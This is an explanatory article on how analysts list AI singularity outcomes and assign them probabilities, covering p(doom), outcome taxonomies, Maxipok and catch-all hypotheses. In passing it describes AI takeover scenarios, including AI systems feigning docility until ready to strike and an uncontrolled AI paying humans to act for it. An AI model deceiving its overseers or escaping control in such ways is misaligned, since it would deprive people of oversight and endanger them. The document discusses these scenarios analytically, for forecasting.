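# Assigning probabilities to many singularity scenarios

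## What it means to put a probability on a singularity outcome

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, usually through artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than humans, after which events would be very different and hard to predict. Some people who expect one foresee human extinction, others foresee an age of plenty under human control, and many give some probability to both and to outcomes in between. Analysts can list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability, and use the probabilities to help decide what to fund, study or legislate. The arithmetic is simple, but good estimates are hard to get because no singularity has ever happened, the boundaries between possible outcomes are unclear, and longer lists require more conditional estimates.

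### Senses of the word

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, ranging from progress that becomes infinite in a finite time to the inflexion point at which growth starts to slow. It identifies three major groups: the intelligence explosion, accelerating change and the prediction horizon. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described these three as separate schools of thought on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog in 2007.

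The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better successor, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned the argument into three steps: there will be human-level AI, this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will soon lead to superintelligence. He puts superintelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step has the condition "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination or active prevention that keep intelligent systems from creating further ones.

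Accelerating change is the claim that technology as a whole advances at a growing pace because new tools speed up the making of newer ones, so people who judge the future by the recent past expect too little. The strong form is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves and that one can predict dates from them. According to the discussion site LessWrong, the inventor Ray Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045.

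For Vinge a singularity was also a limit on foresight, "a point where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky explains the reasoning behind the strong version of this view. Just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it will do.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims of the three schools support each other, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's hardware curves to 2099 assumes both that smarter minds will not change the curves and that the world those minds make is foreseeable. So two people who each put 50% on "the singularity" may have different events in mind. The intelligence explosion works best for listing outcomes because it is an event that either happens or does not.

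The prediction horizon is a standing objection to assigning these probabilities. If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, any list of outcomes is fiction. But the Deep Blue argument supports only a weaker claim, since a club player who cannot guess the machine's next move can still predict with great confidence that he will lose. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes a similar example from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in which someone stands on a watershed where an imperceptible deviation determines which of two valleys he descends into. Nobody can predict which valley he will enter, but both are known, and one can still ask how likely each is. Vinge himself discussed possible outcomes beyond the horizon, including human extinction and a world in which minds of roughly human grade do menial work inside larger ones.

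The objection still has some force, though it is weaker against broad categories such as "humans extinct" than against detailed ones. Anyone who draws up a list should expect to have missed something.

### Route and outcome

A singularity scenario can describe the route the transition takes, its outcome, or both. The route covers what people build first, who builds it and how fast the world changes after that. The outcome is the lasting state of the world afterwards: who or what is left, how well off they are, and who is in control.

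Much of the field's vocabulary describes routes to a singularity. Vinge listed four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Sandberg adds that a singularity may be local, with one entity or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy moving together, and that its timescale may be anywhere from computer speed to historical time. *Three types of intelligence explosion* sorts routes by the feedback loops they require. AI-driven improvements in software might be enough alone, or they might also need AI-driven advances in chip technology, or in both chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

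A person could know all of this about a coming singularity and still not know how it ends. *AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers from the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in early 2025, leaves the ending open. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes it as a single path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, followed by two possible endpoints. Chalmers considers only the place of humans and names four outcomes: extinction, isolation from the AI systems, life as their inferiors, and integration with them.

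Putting routes and outcomes on the same list leads to errors. "Fast takeoff" and "human extinction" can both come true, so their probabilities need not add up to any particular total. A usable list is a partition, meaning that exactly one of its categories will come true. Routes still belong in the calculation as conditions. Chalmers argues that emulated or enhanced human brains would probably keep basic human values, while the values of an AI designed from scratch would depend on what its makers managed to instil. If he is right, the probability of a good outcome depends on which comes first.

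### The rules of probability

With no past singularities to count, a probability here cannot be a frequency, as it is for car accidents. It is a degree of belief, or credence. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". To hold a credence of 0.2 in extinction is to be as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blind, from an urn with 20 red balls in 100. (The more familiar gloss, in terms of the bets a person would accept, works badly for extinction, since nobody would be around to collect.)

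Two people can hold different credences without either making an arithmetic mistake, because the rules of probability govern how one person's credences fit together. Each credence must lie between 0 and 1, and the credences across a partition must sum to 1. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

A conditional probability, P(A|B), is the probability of A assuming B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is not zero. For example, P(humans lose control | singularity) = 0.32 means that humans have a 32% chance of losing control if a singularity happens. It doesn't measure how likely a singularity is. Armstrong and Sotala, who classify predictions about AI, treat scenarios as conditional predictions. One of their examples is that if human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment. This claim can be sound even if nobody ever builds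 such a system.

The chain rule gives the probability that two things both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

If human-level AI before 2100 (A) has probability 0.6, and a singularity (B) has probability 0.75 given such AI, then the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The probability that a third event C also happens is 0.45 × P(C | A and B), and each added factor is conditional on all the earlier events.

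The law of total probability puts a single figure together from several conditional ones. If B₁ to Bₙ form a partition, then

P(A) = P(B₁) × P(A|B₁) + … + P(Bₙ) × P(A|Bₙ)

Suppose that a singularity, if it happens, has a 0.4 probability of following a fast route and a 0.6 probability of following a slow one. Suppose also that humans lose control with probability 0.5 on the fast route and 0.2 on the slow one. The overall probability of losing control, given a singularity, is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. A forecaster who cares only about outcomes can use the routes to calculate this total and then ignore them.

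Expected value is the sum of each category's probability times its value. The table splits the 0.32 into two outcomes and scores each on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best category is 100.

| Outcome, given a singularity | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 0.68 | 100 | 68 |
| Humans survive without control | 0.20 | 30 | 6 |
| Humans extinct | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
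| Sum | 1.00 | | 74 |

The entries in the value column are moral judgements, which can't be derived from forecasts. Chalmers distinguishes how good a world would be for a person and the people they care about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. He thinks that replacing humans entirely with nonhuman systems is plausibly bad on the first measure, but that there is a case for calling it good on the second. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about the total.

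### Who makes the estimates, and for what

Philosophers, forecasting groups, expert panels, investors and the heads of AI companies all publish forecasts about advanced AI, and people use them for different purposes. For those who set research priorities, Chalmers asks which constraints on the design of AI, such as limits on the systems' values or their access to the world, would maximise the expected value of the result. A donor with a fixed sum has to ask how far each possible grant would shift probability from worse categories of outcome to better ones.

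Policy decisions also depend on these probabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends, among other things, spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. The value of doing so depends on how likely it is that a small group of people, rather than a machine, ends up in charge. Individuals also use the estimates when deciding whether to begin a long professional training or how much to save for old age, and for them the date may matter as much as the outcome.

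The forecast dates are decades apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it is a conditional probability, and a reader who thinks a slowdown quite likely has to weight it accordingly.

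In spring 2026, an expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 as its median year for AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares that figure with the bare prediction "AGI 2027" in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. The panel defined AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. Lee points out that Benaich gave no definition, so part of the gap may exist because the two forecasts are about different things. According to the institute's own report of June 2026, the panel's median year is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

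Near-term forecasts have also shifted. In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected and, according to Observer, moved their AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. By November, new estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research had moved their forecasts and their colleagues' earlier again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the preceding 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to discount the later dates somewhat, but they are little evidence of how a singularity would turn out.

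### The probability of doom

In conversation, people often reduce the list of outcomes to a single number, the "probability of doom" or p(doom), which divides outcomes into doom and everything else. This division suits a view that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects but describes as common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use aligned AI to solve all their other problems.

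The paper objects that other dangers remain, including a takeover by whoever controls the AI, new weapons, and bad early decisions about the rights of digital beings. Some of these would arrive before aligned superintelligence, so people cannot leave them for it to solve. If that is correct, "everything else" includes some very bad futures.

A single p(doom) figure also leaves unclear which outcome counts as doom and whether the estimate assumes a singularity. Someone who holds the invented beliefs above could truthfully report 32% (loss of control, given a singularity), 12% (extinction, given a singularity), 14% (human-level AI by 2100, then a singularity, then loss of control) or 5% (the same, but ending in extinction). Now suppose a safety programme would turn half of the extinction cases into survival without control. If doom means loss of control, p(doom) stays at 32% and the programme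 looks worthless, even though it raises the expected value from 74 to 75.8.

Two categories are therefore too few for many decisions, but nobody can estimate probabilities for several hundred. Anyone who chooses a number in between has to work out how to divide the outcomes so that exactly one category comes true, how to estimate the probability of each category, and how to use those probabilities to compare options.

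## Choosing how to divide the outcomes

Before assigning probabilities, an analyst has to decide which differences between futures matter. Someone who asks only about extinction will treat two futures with surviving humans as the same, even if people run the world in one and live as an AI's pets in the other. Published lists have mostly divided the possibilities by the route to the singularity, by whether humans survive and still live recognisable lives, by how much control humans keep, or by how good the result is.

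### By route

A 2011 LessWrong outline divides the outcomes by which technology comes first. One is uploading, or copying a human brain into software. Another is intelligence amplification, which covers cloning exceptionally gifted people, genetic enhancement, drugs, and direct links between brains and computers. The last is "code", an AI that people write from scratch.

The outline then splits each branch. Uploaded people might make themselves superintelligent before taking over the world, take over by acting together as one "superorganism", or go on competing with nobody in charge. The outline divides the code branch by the project's size and secrecy, whether one AI races ahead or several compete, and whether a tolerable result comes from planning or luck. Luck could mean, for example, that competing AI systems respect human property rights because it suits them.

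These distinctions help someone who wants to influence how a singularity comes about, but they don't specify its outcome. The outline also covers only futures in which humanity or its values survive in some form, so its probabilities would add up to the chance of avoiding disaster rather than to 1.

### By survival and resemblance to the present

Bart Bussmann's *60+ Possible Futures* is a much longer list, which he describes as a brainstorm. It sorts futures into eight groups, first by whether they include AGI, then by whether humans survive, and then by how much the survivors and their surroundings still resemble today's.

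| Group | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI: people prevent it | 10 | A treaty caps computing power |
| No AGI: humans die out first | 3 | A meteor or supervolcano |
| No AGI: history takes another path | 4 | Innovation stops |
| No AGI: strange factors | 5 | AGI proves theoretically impossible |
| AGI: humans die | 8 | An AI turns everyone into paperclips |
| AGI: survival, fairly normal life | 23 | AI does all the work and people retire |
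| AGI: survival as very different humans | 11 | Much of the population lives as uploads |
| AGI: survival in an optimised universe | 9 | An AI spreads the values of 2027 everywhere |

The list has 73 entries, 22 of them without AGI. Someone estimating probabilities given an AI-driven singularity can drop those 22, but someone estimating them for the future as a whole can't.

Bussmann invited readers to propose additions. A new entry must not substantially overlap with an existing one, and he must think it has at least a 0.01% chance of happening. The threshold keeps out very little, since as many as 10,000 mutually exclusive entries could all meet it.

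Resemblance to the present is also a poor guide to how good a future is. The group with "very different humans" includes a future in which an AI fills the universe with simulated people living in paradise, and another in which an AI tortures billions of copies of everyone who failed to help create it. A single probability for that group wouldn't help anyone compare good futures with bad ones.

### By control and wellbeing

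Globaia's *How It Could Go* is an interactive map of 26 ways in which people and AI might coexist. The horizontal axis shows how much control humans retain, and the vertical axis shows how well they fare. Users can add eight routes to an AI takeover, for a total of 34 points. The map separates control from wellbeing, which people often conflate. For example, people would fare well but have little control under a benevolent AI that made every decision, while a human dictator with obedient AI could keep humans in control and make nearly everyone miserable.

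Globaia observes that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control, but the share of scenarios with that outcome isn't its probability. If the map included ten more scenarios in which humans stay in charge, the share would fall without any change in how likely humans are to surrender control.

To turn points on a map into a partition, an analyst has to divide the map into regions. Dividing each of the two axes into low, medium and high, for example, gives nine cells. Every future belongs in one of them, including futures that nobody has described.

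### By value

Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, divide futures by how good they are. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use seven bins:

- Strong Utopia: the future reaches at least 95% of its potential value.
- Weak Utopia: it falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations in which far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
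- Pretty Good: it is worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022.
- Conscious Meh: it is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and it contains a lot of conscious experience.
- Unconscious Meh: the same, with little or no conscious experience.
- Weak Dystopia: it is worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as the last bin.
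- Strong Dystopia: it is about as bad as physically possible.

Bensinger asked Soares how likely each bin was under each of four assumptions. In the first, humans solve every problem of aiming superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want. In the second, they build a superintelligence without solving those problems. In the third, a random alien species arrives tomorrow with AI aligned to its own goals and takes over. In the fourth, which Soares considers unrealistic, humans never develop advanced AI or radically enhance their own intelligence.

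Soares calls his answers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". He gave them as odds, so a column with 1 in one row and 9 in another means 10% and 90%. The entry "~0" means more than zero but less than 0.5%.

| Bin | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI | Aliens with aligned AI | "Unboosted humans" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | ~0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | ~0 | ~0 | 1 | 5 |
| Pretty Good | ~0 | ~0 | 40 | 7 |
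| Conscious Meh | ~0 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Unconscious Meh | ~0 | 9 | 25 | 14 |
| Weak Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | 5 | 1 |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

The figures for unboosted humans are a mixture of three cases. Soares thinks, at odds of 4 to 1, that humans without superintelligence would eventually lose their part of the universe to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He therefore gives a 50% chance that aliens take over, 30% that a misaligned alien-built AI does, and 20% that humans keep control.

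For the two kinds of takeover he reuses the odds in the table. For humans who keep control he gives separate odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0, from Strong Utopia down to Strong Dystopia. Dividing each number by the total of its set turns the odds into probabilities, and the law of total probability combines them. For Weak Utopia, treating "~0" as zero, the sum is

0.2 × 50/73 + 0.5 × 1/92 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 0.142

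The same calculation gives 3.3% for Strong Utopia, 22.3% for Pretty Good, 15.2% for Conscious Meh, 42.0% for Unconscious Meh and 3.0% for Weak Dystopia. Dividing all six percentages by three and rounding gives 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1, the odds in the table.

The mixture depends more on the alien scenarios than on the human ones. Soares gives humans an 82% chance of at least a Weak Utopia if they keep control, compared with about 18% in the mixture. Of the 42 percentage points in Unconscious Meh, 27 come from alien-built AI. Because he published the weights, a reader who doubts that humanity will ever meet aliens can change the weights and keep his other estimates.

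### Overlaps and gaps

A list of outcomes should pass four checks before anyone assigns probabilities to it. To form a partition, the categories must exclude each other and together cover every possible future. Their wording should lead two judges to classify the same future the same way. A future should also stay in its category once it gets there. None of the published lists passes all four checks.

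Bussmann's list fails the first check because some of its entries overlap. One entry is AGI developing gradually over decades or centuries, and another is humanity retiring while AI does the work, but the first could lead to the second. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to the first, 20% to the second and 15% to both happening (invented numbers). The chance of at least one is 30 + 20 − 15 = 35%, but simply adding the two entries would give 50%.

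Overlaps are hard to avoid even for someone watching for them. A reader of Bussmann's list proposed a "Transcendent AI" that withdraws to another level of physical reality and leaves people alone. Bussmann first replied that this was close enough to "Far far away AI", which leaves for another galaxy, but the list now has both. Another reader expected a hybrid of several entries, in which AI and human enhancement develop together. Some people would end up enhanced, some simulated, some left behind and some "lazy in paradise".

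The 2011 outline had a similar problem. A reader objected that intelligence amplification and AI complement each other, so it makes little sense to ask which comes first. The outline's author suggested asking instead when pure machine intelligences overtake enhanced humans in total intelligence, power or wealth. The reader answered that a human with a robot army hardly differs from a robot army, which would make the moment of overtaking hard to measure. The author kept the division and added a category for simultaneous development, but someone still has to decide how close together the two must arrive to count as simultaneous.

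More careful wording would solve only part of the problem, because futures differ in many ways at once and the differences combine freely. Under "code", the outline lists four sizes of project, a spectrum from open to secret, seven explanations for a good result (three planned approaches and four kinds of luck), and a choice between one leading AI and several competitors. Even if secrecy has only two settings, there are 4 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 112 combinations, and few of them are obviously impossible. In a list of a dozen scenarios, descriptions that mention only one or two features will overlap, while descriptions that mention every feature will leave out most of the combinations.

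Dividing outcomes with yes-or-no questions covers every possible future, because each future gets one answer or the other. In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists five outcomes and claims that one of them must happen: the world permanently lacks AGI, humans keep control of AGI and this ends in catastrophe or doesn't, or AGIs take control and this ends in catastrophe or doesn't.

The theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak give a list with almost the same structure in *Five Worlds of AI*. In "AI-Fizzle", AI progress stalls. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI is as important as the industrial revolution but remains a tool, and its effects are mostly good in Futurama and mostly bad in AI-Dystopia. In "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", AI systems are more like a new species, which looks after people in Singularia and wipes them out in Paperclipalypse. Aaronson and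 Barak deliberately chose extreme cases, and they say that the world may end up in a mixture of the five or in something that none of them describes.

When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world was in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson answered that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees life as a cyborg as "heaven, hell, or neither". On that answer the list does have a place for cyborgs, but people with different values will disagree about where it is. (A catch-all category would close any other gap, though someone then has to estimate its probability.)

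### Disputed and shifting categories

The same kind of disagreement affects Mowshowitz's five results. Suppose a government orders an AI to win a war, and the AI wins it in a way that kills most of humanity. One judge might blame the humans who gave the order, and another might blame the AI. If an AI governs well, some people will call that a success, while others will say that losing control of the future is itself a catastrophe. People even disagree about whether human extinction must count as a catastrophe if the AIs that remain are valuable in their own right. Mowshowitz thinks these disputes are an underappreciated reason why estimates of the probability of doom differ.

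A judge might also lack the facts. Mowshowitz points out that an AI outside human control could pay people to act for it, and outsiders might then be unable to tell whether the people or the AI were in charge.

Control is a matter of degree, even when all the facts are known. A democratic government is "mostly in power", and Vinding notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. A list that offers only "humans in control" and "AI in control" needs a threshold, and any threshold will separate some futures that are nearly identical. Dividing futures by value has the same problem, since a future with 96% of its potential value is a Strong Utopia and one with 94% is at best a Weak Utopia.

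Precise definitions make judges agree more often, but they can leave out what the category was meant to capture. Suppose "humans in control" means that human officials have the legal and technical power to switch off every AI. Two judges could check that, but they would have to say that humans are in control even if an AI had persuaded the officials never to use this power.

With value-based categories, judges also need a moral theory, because they can't say whether a future reaches 95% of its potential value without deciding what is valuable. Soares and Bensinger use what they call cosmopolitan values, which welcome very different kinds of minds but still prefer some futures to others. They think humanity might, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of unconscious but interesting creatures to an empty one. Someone who believes that only conscious experience matters would value the two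 equally. The line between Meh and Weak Dystopia depends on whether a universe is better than nothing, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every fact about the lives in it.

Isaac Grosof, a reader of Aaronson and Barak's post, used a different moral standard to separate their last two worlds, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. He counts any future whose inhabitants have interesting and joyous lives as Singularia, whether or not they are human. He would therefore classify a thriving civilisation of AIs that had wiped out humanity as Singularia, although it fits the post's description of Paperclipalypse.

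Suppositions can also include moral terms by accident. In the comments on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, one reader asked whether "misaligned AI" was bad by definition. The reply was that misaligned AI could be bad to very different degrees, and that an AI which did what humans want without any effort to steer it would count as aligned by default. Another reader pictured aligned AI spread among many owners who follow their short-term incentives "off a cliff", and cut the odds of a good outcome by about a factor of two. Under the same supposition, Soares thought there was almost no chance of an outcome worse than Strong Utopia. Their disagreement may be more about what it means to have solved every problem of aiming an AI than about the future.

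The last check is whether a future could move from one category to another. A reader of the 2011 outline noted that competing uploads could later produce a single ruler, or build an AI that causes an intelligence explosion. The author added both as subdivisions. Aaronson and Barak took their format from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five possible worlds, one for each way of resolving certain open problems in mathematics. A mathematical conjecture is permanently true or false, so people have always lived in one of Impagliazzo's worlds without knowing which. AI's effects, by contrast, depend partly on discoveries, laws and social choices, and Aaronson and Barak say that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another. In Paperclipalypse, the AI systems may pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike, and until then an observer would think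 the world was Futurama.

Mowshowitz deals with change by asking which situations could be equilibria. If many people each control an AGI, he expects that some will set theirs free, as people have already tried to do with Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot. That situation would therefore give way to another. A world in which one group controls every AGI could last if that group has solved alignment and nobody else builds an AGI.

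An analyst could limit the list to lasting situations, or could choose a date and ask what the world will be like on that day. A date is easy to apply, but the world may be halfway through a change on that day. Limiting the list to lasting situations avoids this problem, but the judges must then decide when change has stopped.

### The case for two categories

Much of this difficulty would disappear if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, because two categories would then be enough. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call this assumption Dichotomy and show that it would justify Maxipok, a principle proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They read Maxipok as making the reduction of existential risk the sole priority for people who want to improve the long-term future and who care about all periods equally. An existential risk is one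 that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Soares's numbers for AI fit it closely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that people build aligned superintelligence and a 60% chance that they build a misaligned one. His odds then give about 40% to Strong Utopia, about 60% to the two kinds of Meh combined, and almost nothing to the other four bins.

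One argument for Dichotomy is that a society which survives will very likely reach a near-best form. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* sets out several ways this could happen. Near-best futures might be so common that society reaches one without aiming carefully. If they are rare, society as a whole might still come to hold the right moral view and act on it, or a few people might hold that view and get most of what they want by compromising with everyone else. A second argument is that value may have an upper limit. If it does, and the limit is easy to approach, most surviving civilisations could be almost as good as possible, and the differences among them would hardly matter.

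*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that a near-best future is hard to reach, partly because the value of a future may be a product of several factors rather than a sum. A serious failure in one factor would then reduce the total value sharply, however good the others were. A hypothetical future that scores 90% on four factors and 10% on a fifth would have a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7% of the maximum. A society could be rich, peaceful and free and still lose most of its potential value by mistreating the digital minds that do its work. If value works this way, surviving futures would vary widely in value instead of clustering near the maximum.

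Middling futures might also be permanent. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that the coming century could lock in particular values, institutions and distributions of power, and that people today can influence whether and when this happens and what gets locked in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one way this could happen. Star systems seem easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. A treaty on how to divide them could then have lasting effects without changing the chance of extinction.

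A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against Maxipok* objects that the paper argues against too strong a version of Dichotomy. The commenter finds a weaker version plausible, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes leave a world less than 10% as good as it could otherwise have been. Outcomes would then still fall into two clusters, but most locked-in futures would be in the bad one with extinction, even though people survive in them.

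Distinguishing between better and worse forms of survival makes a large practical difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extinction has a probability of 20% and a value of 0, a mediocre lock-in has a probability of 70% and a value of 8, and a near-best future has a probability of 10% and a value of 100. One programme cuts the risk of extinction by a percentage point and keeps the other two outcomes in their seven-to-one ratio. It raises expected value by 0.01 × (7/8 × 8 + 1/8 × 100), or about 0.2. Another programme moves a percentage point from mediocre to near-best and raises expected value by 0.01 × 92, or about 0.9. The second programme does more than four times as much good, but it would appear to do nothing if we tracked only survival.

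So even if the weaker version of Dichotomy is right, the two categories should be "near-best" and "everything else", not survival and extinction. Judges would then have to agree on what a near-best future would be, which is the hardest part of defining value. The case for the stronger version rests on guesses about moral progress after a singularity, and there is no example to test them against. An analyst who isn't sure the stronger version is right should keep at least one category for futures in which people survive but much of the potential value is lost.

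### Matching the line to the decision

A division is useful if the decision at hand could move probability from one category to another. Someone deciding whether to build shelters against an engineered pandemic mainly needs to separate survival from extinction. Someone deciding how much to save for old age mainly needs to separate futures where money and retirement work roughly as they do now from futures where they don't. Bussmann's "somewhat normal" group comes closer to capturing that distinction than Soares and Bensinger's bins, since a person might need no savings in either a Strong Utopia or a universe full of paperclips.

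Legislators need to know whether AI will remain a tool. Aaronson and Barak think regulation would matter little in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, they would want antitrust and open-science rules to keep power from concentrating, and trials before mass deployment, somewhat like drug trials. In Singularia, regulation would be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed things up. In Paperclipalypse, ordinary rules would delay the end by a few years at most, and only a worldwide ban backed by military force might prevent it. Dividing the outcomes by wellbeing alone would group Futurama with Singularia and AI-Dystopia with Paperclipalypse, although the two scenarios in each pair call for very different laws.

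A competition authority worried about who owns the data centres needs to divide the outcomes by who is in control, distinguishing between groups of humans as well as between humans and AI. Otherwise, "humans in control" would include both a democracy and a dictatorship. A funder choosing between research on brain emulation and AI alignment could affect which technology comes first, so it needs to estimate the probability of each outcome separately for each route to the singularity.

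A donor comparing projects as different as a pandemic shelter and a space treaty eventually has to compare them by value, because no other measure covers both. It is usually easier to sort futures by survival and control first, then give each category a value. Two people with different moral views can then use the same probabilities with their own values. This approach makes the list longer, however. Three levels of control and three of wellbeing make nine categories, and tracking four possible routes as well makes 36, each needing a probability.

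## Leaving probability for outcomes nobody has listed

Before dividing probability among nine categories, or 36, an analyst has to decide how much to reserve for the catch-all, which covers futures that none of them describes. The catch-all's probability is the hardest on the list to set, because nobody can picture anything specific in it.

A list built from yes-or-no questions leaves no gaps, but it still has a catch-all that isn't labelled as one. A category such as "humans survive" includes all the surviving futures that nobody has thought of, and an analyst who tries to say how good that category is will have to account for those futures.

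### Why nobody can calculate it

The same problem comes up in science, where the true theory may be one that no scientist has proposed. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony accounted for this possibility with a separate "catch-all hypothesis" that all the available theories are false. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* applies the idea to eliminative inference, in which people rule out theories until one remains and conclude that it is true. If there are plausible theories nobody has thought of, that conclusion isn't warranted. Someone who argues that AI won't kill everyone and therefore expects an age of plenty is making this kind of inference.

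Evidence normally changes the probability of a hypothesis according to the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "humans in charge", 30% to "one AI in charge" and 10% to the catch-all (all numbers here are invented). New evidence then arrives with a likelihood of 0.2 under the first category and 0.4 under the second. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.12 for both, so the two categories are now equally probable.

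To calculate the probabilities of the two named categories, the forecaster also needs the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all. That likelihood is an average over futures nobody has described, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, the named categories get 50% each. If it is 1, they get about 35% each and the catch-all gets 29%. The value of the catch-all is unknown for the same reason, which matters when the forecaster compares options.

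The statistician G. A. Barnard raised this difficulty in a discussion published in 1962 and reposted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). He said that probabilities sum to one only if they cover every possibility, and he thought it "just not true" that anyone can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Likelihoods don't have to sum to anything, so people can compare two hypotheses without knowing what else is possible. In the example, the named categories are equal whatever the catch-all's likelihood is. Shimony suggested leaving the catch-all without a number. A forecaster who did so could still report the ratio between the named categories, but couldn't calculate an expected value for the whole list.

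In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson question whether the catch-all makes sense. Defining it as everything left over seems to require a grasp of all the possibilities, including ones a person can't describe. They accept that people have credences in all sorts of vague propositions, and that a catch-all could be one of them, but they doubt that rationality requires everyone to have one. However, if a forecaster publishes a list of singularity outcomes without a catch-all, and the named categories sum to 100%, the forecaster has claimed to be certain that the list is complete.

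### The fault-tree experiment

People who do include a catch-all tend to make it too small. The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (1978), in which the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied cars that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

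The three psychologists described the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, and two groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. In the instructions, the psychologists warned all the students that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

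Students who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree gave 39.0% to the starting system, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8% to "other". With those three branches gone, "other" should have received 46.8%, but students who saw the pruned tree gave it 14.0%. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% instead. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. They gave 13 mechanics the full tree and 16 a pruned one.

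| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students assigned about 16% of the missing probability to "other", the second group 28% and the mechanics 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, though the mechanics did somewhat better on these figures. The groups were small. A second study replicated the findings and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of every kind were less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

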